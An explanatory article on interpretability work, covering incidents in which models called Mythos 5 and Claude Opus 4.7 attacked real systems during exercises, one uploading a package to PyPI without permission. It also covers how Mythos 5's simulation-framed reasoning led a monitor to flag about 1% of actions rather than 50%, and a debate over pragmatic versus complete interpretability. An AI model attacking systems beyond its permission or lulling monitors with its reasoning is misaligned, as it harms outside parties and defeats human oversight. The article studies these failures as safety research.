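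| Opus 4.7 | a banner saying that access was not permitted | acted against the target | 69% | 23% |

When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real network, the share of its responses saying that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to act. Only an unambiguous statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, so further proof did not change what it did, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The two models' behaviour therefore needed different explanations, even though both had attacked real systems during similar exercises.

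These experiments identify which parts of the text influenced the models. They don't test the internal signals of doubt, which would take an intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5, such as strengthening a direction for "this is real" in Mythos 5 and checking whether the model stopped. Anthropic reports no such experiment. It calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The researchers say they trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them.

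A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor judged that nobody was being harmed. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic also searched for a root cause in training without using the models' internals. It trained a version of Mythos 5 on more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. This version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. This suggests that leaving out such exercises contributed to the problem, but Anthropic found no single cause. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to do its own investigation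 of the incidents.

Attribution graphs have so far played a larger part in research on planted problems, such as the model trained to have a hidden goal. Each run in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the model that attacked PyPI took nearly 1,900 actions. An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, so investigators would first need to know which of a very large number of tokens to examine.

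### The turn to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, and now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tasks that can be tested on current models, such as suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. Success on Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence that a method will also work on future models, which nobody can study yet.

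Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when these fail. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited the audit as a case where simple steering had beaten complex methods. The system card only partly supports this. Two directions stood out in the long audits because they increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a pair of short prompts, but the other was an autoencoder feature. The simple method performed comparably with far fewer resources, which is still a good reason to try it first.

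The post also describes the audit more confidently than Anthropic did. It says that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the tests, and that suppressing its recognition of the tests revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. Anthropic found no evidence of strategic deception, and the 8% depends on which direction the researchers suppressed and how strongly.

The team's own experience is better support for the new strategy. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few active features. In hindsight, the researchers could not say what a better score meant for any practical use. They learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. They think complete reverse-engineering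 remains far out of reach, though they do not call it useless or say that it should stop.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that there are more incidents to explain, and explaining them often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that their newer models' written reasoning reveals less of what the models are doing. If this continues, developers will have to rely more on directly inspecting models' internal activity.

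### The case for complete graphs

Some researchers object to choosing projects by their expected usefulness. In reply to Nanda and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. He said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years, they might never have begun. Ngo worries that a new generation of researchers will give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence without knowing it was ever a possible goal. Another participant in the discussion replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so anyone who thinks such steps could be enough should generally prefer them.

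Yogesh's more specific objection, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, but the new strategy judges it against less demanding methods that ignore the internals. Projects then survive if they score well, whether or not they led to any understanding. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score, and says NLAs do neither. Nobody can trace which part of the activity produced an NLA's explanation, and the explanation may be invented. Anthropic had this problem in the Mythos 5 investigation, where it could not tell whether "building a justification for continuing" described a hidden motive or just the text.

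In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training. They warned that their experiments were far from airtight and did not conclusively rule out deception. The search also covered only one layer and concentrated on the features that had changed most. A complete and accurate graph could in principle settle the question. But nobody can yet build one for a production model, because repeated searches for even a simple circuit return different edges, and researchers still disagree about whether the nodes should be neurons or learned features.

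Some teams have changed course, but other researchers are still trying to reverse engineer neural networks. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in this area. It lists Bushnaq, Geiger, Leo Gao and Anthropic's Chris Olah among them.
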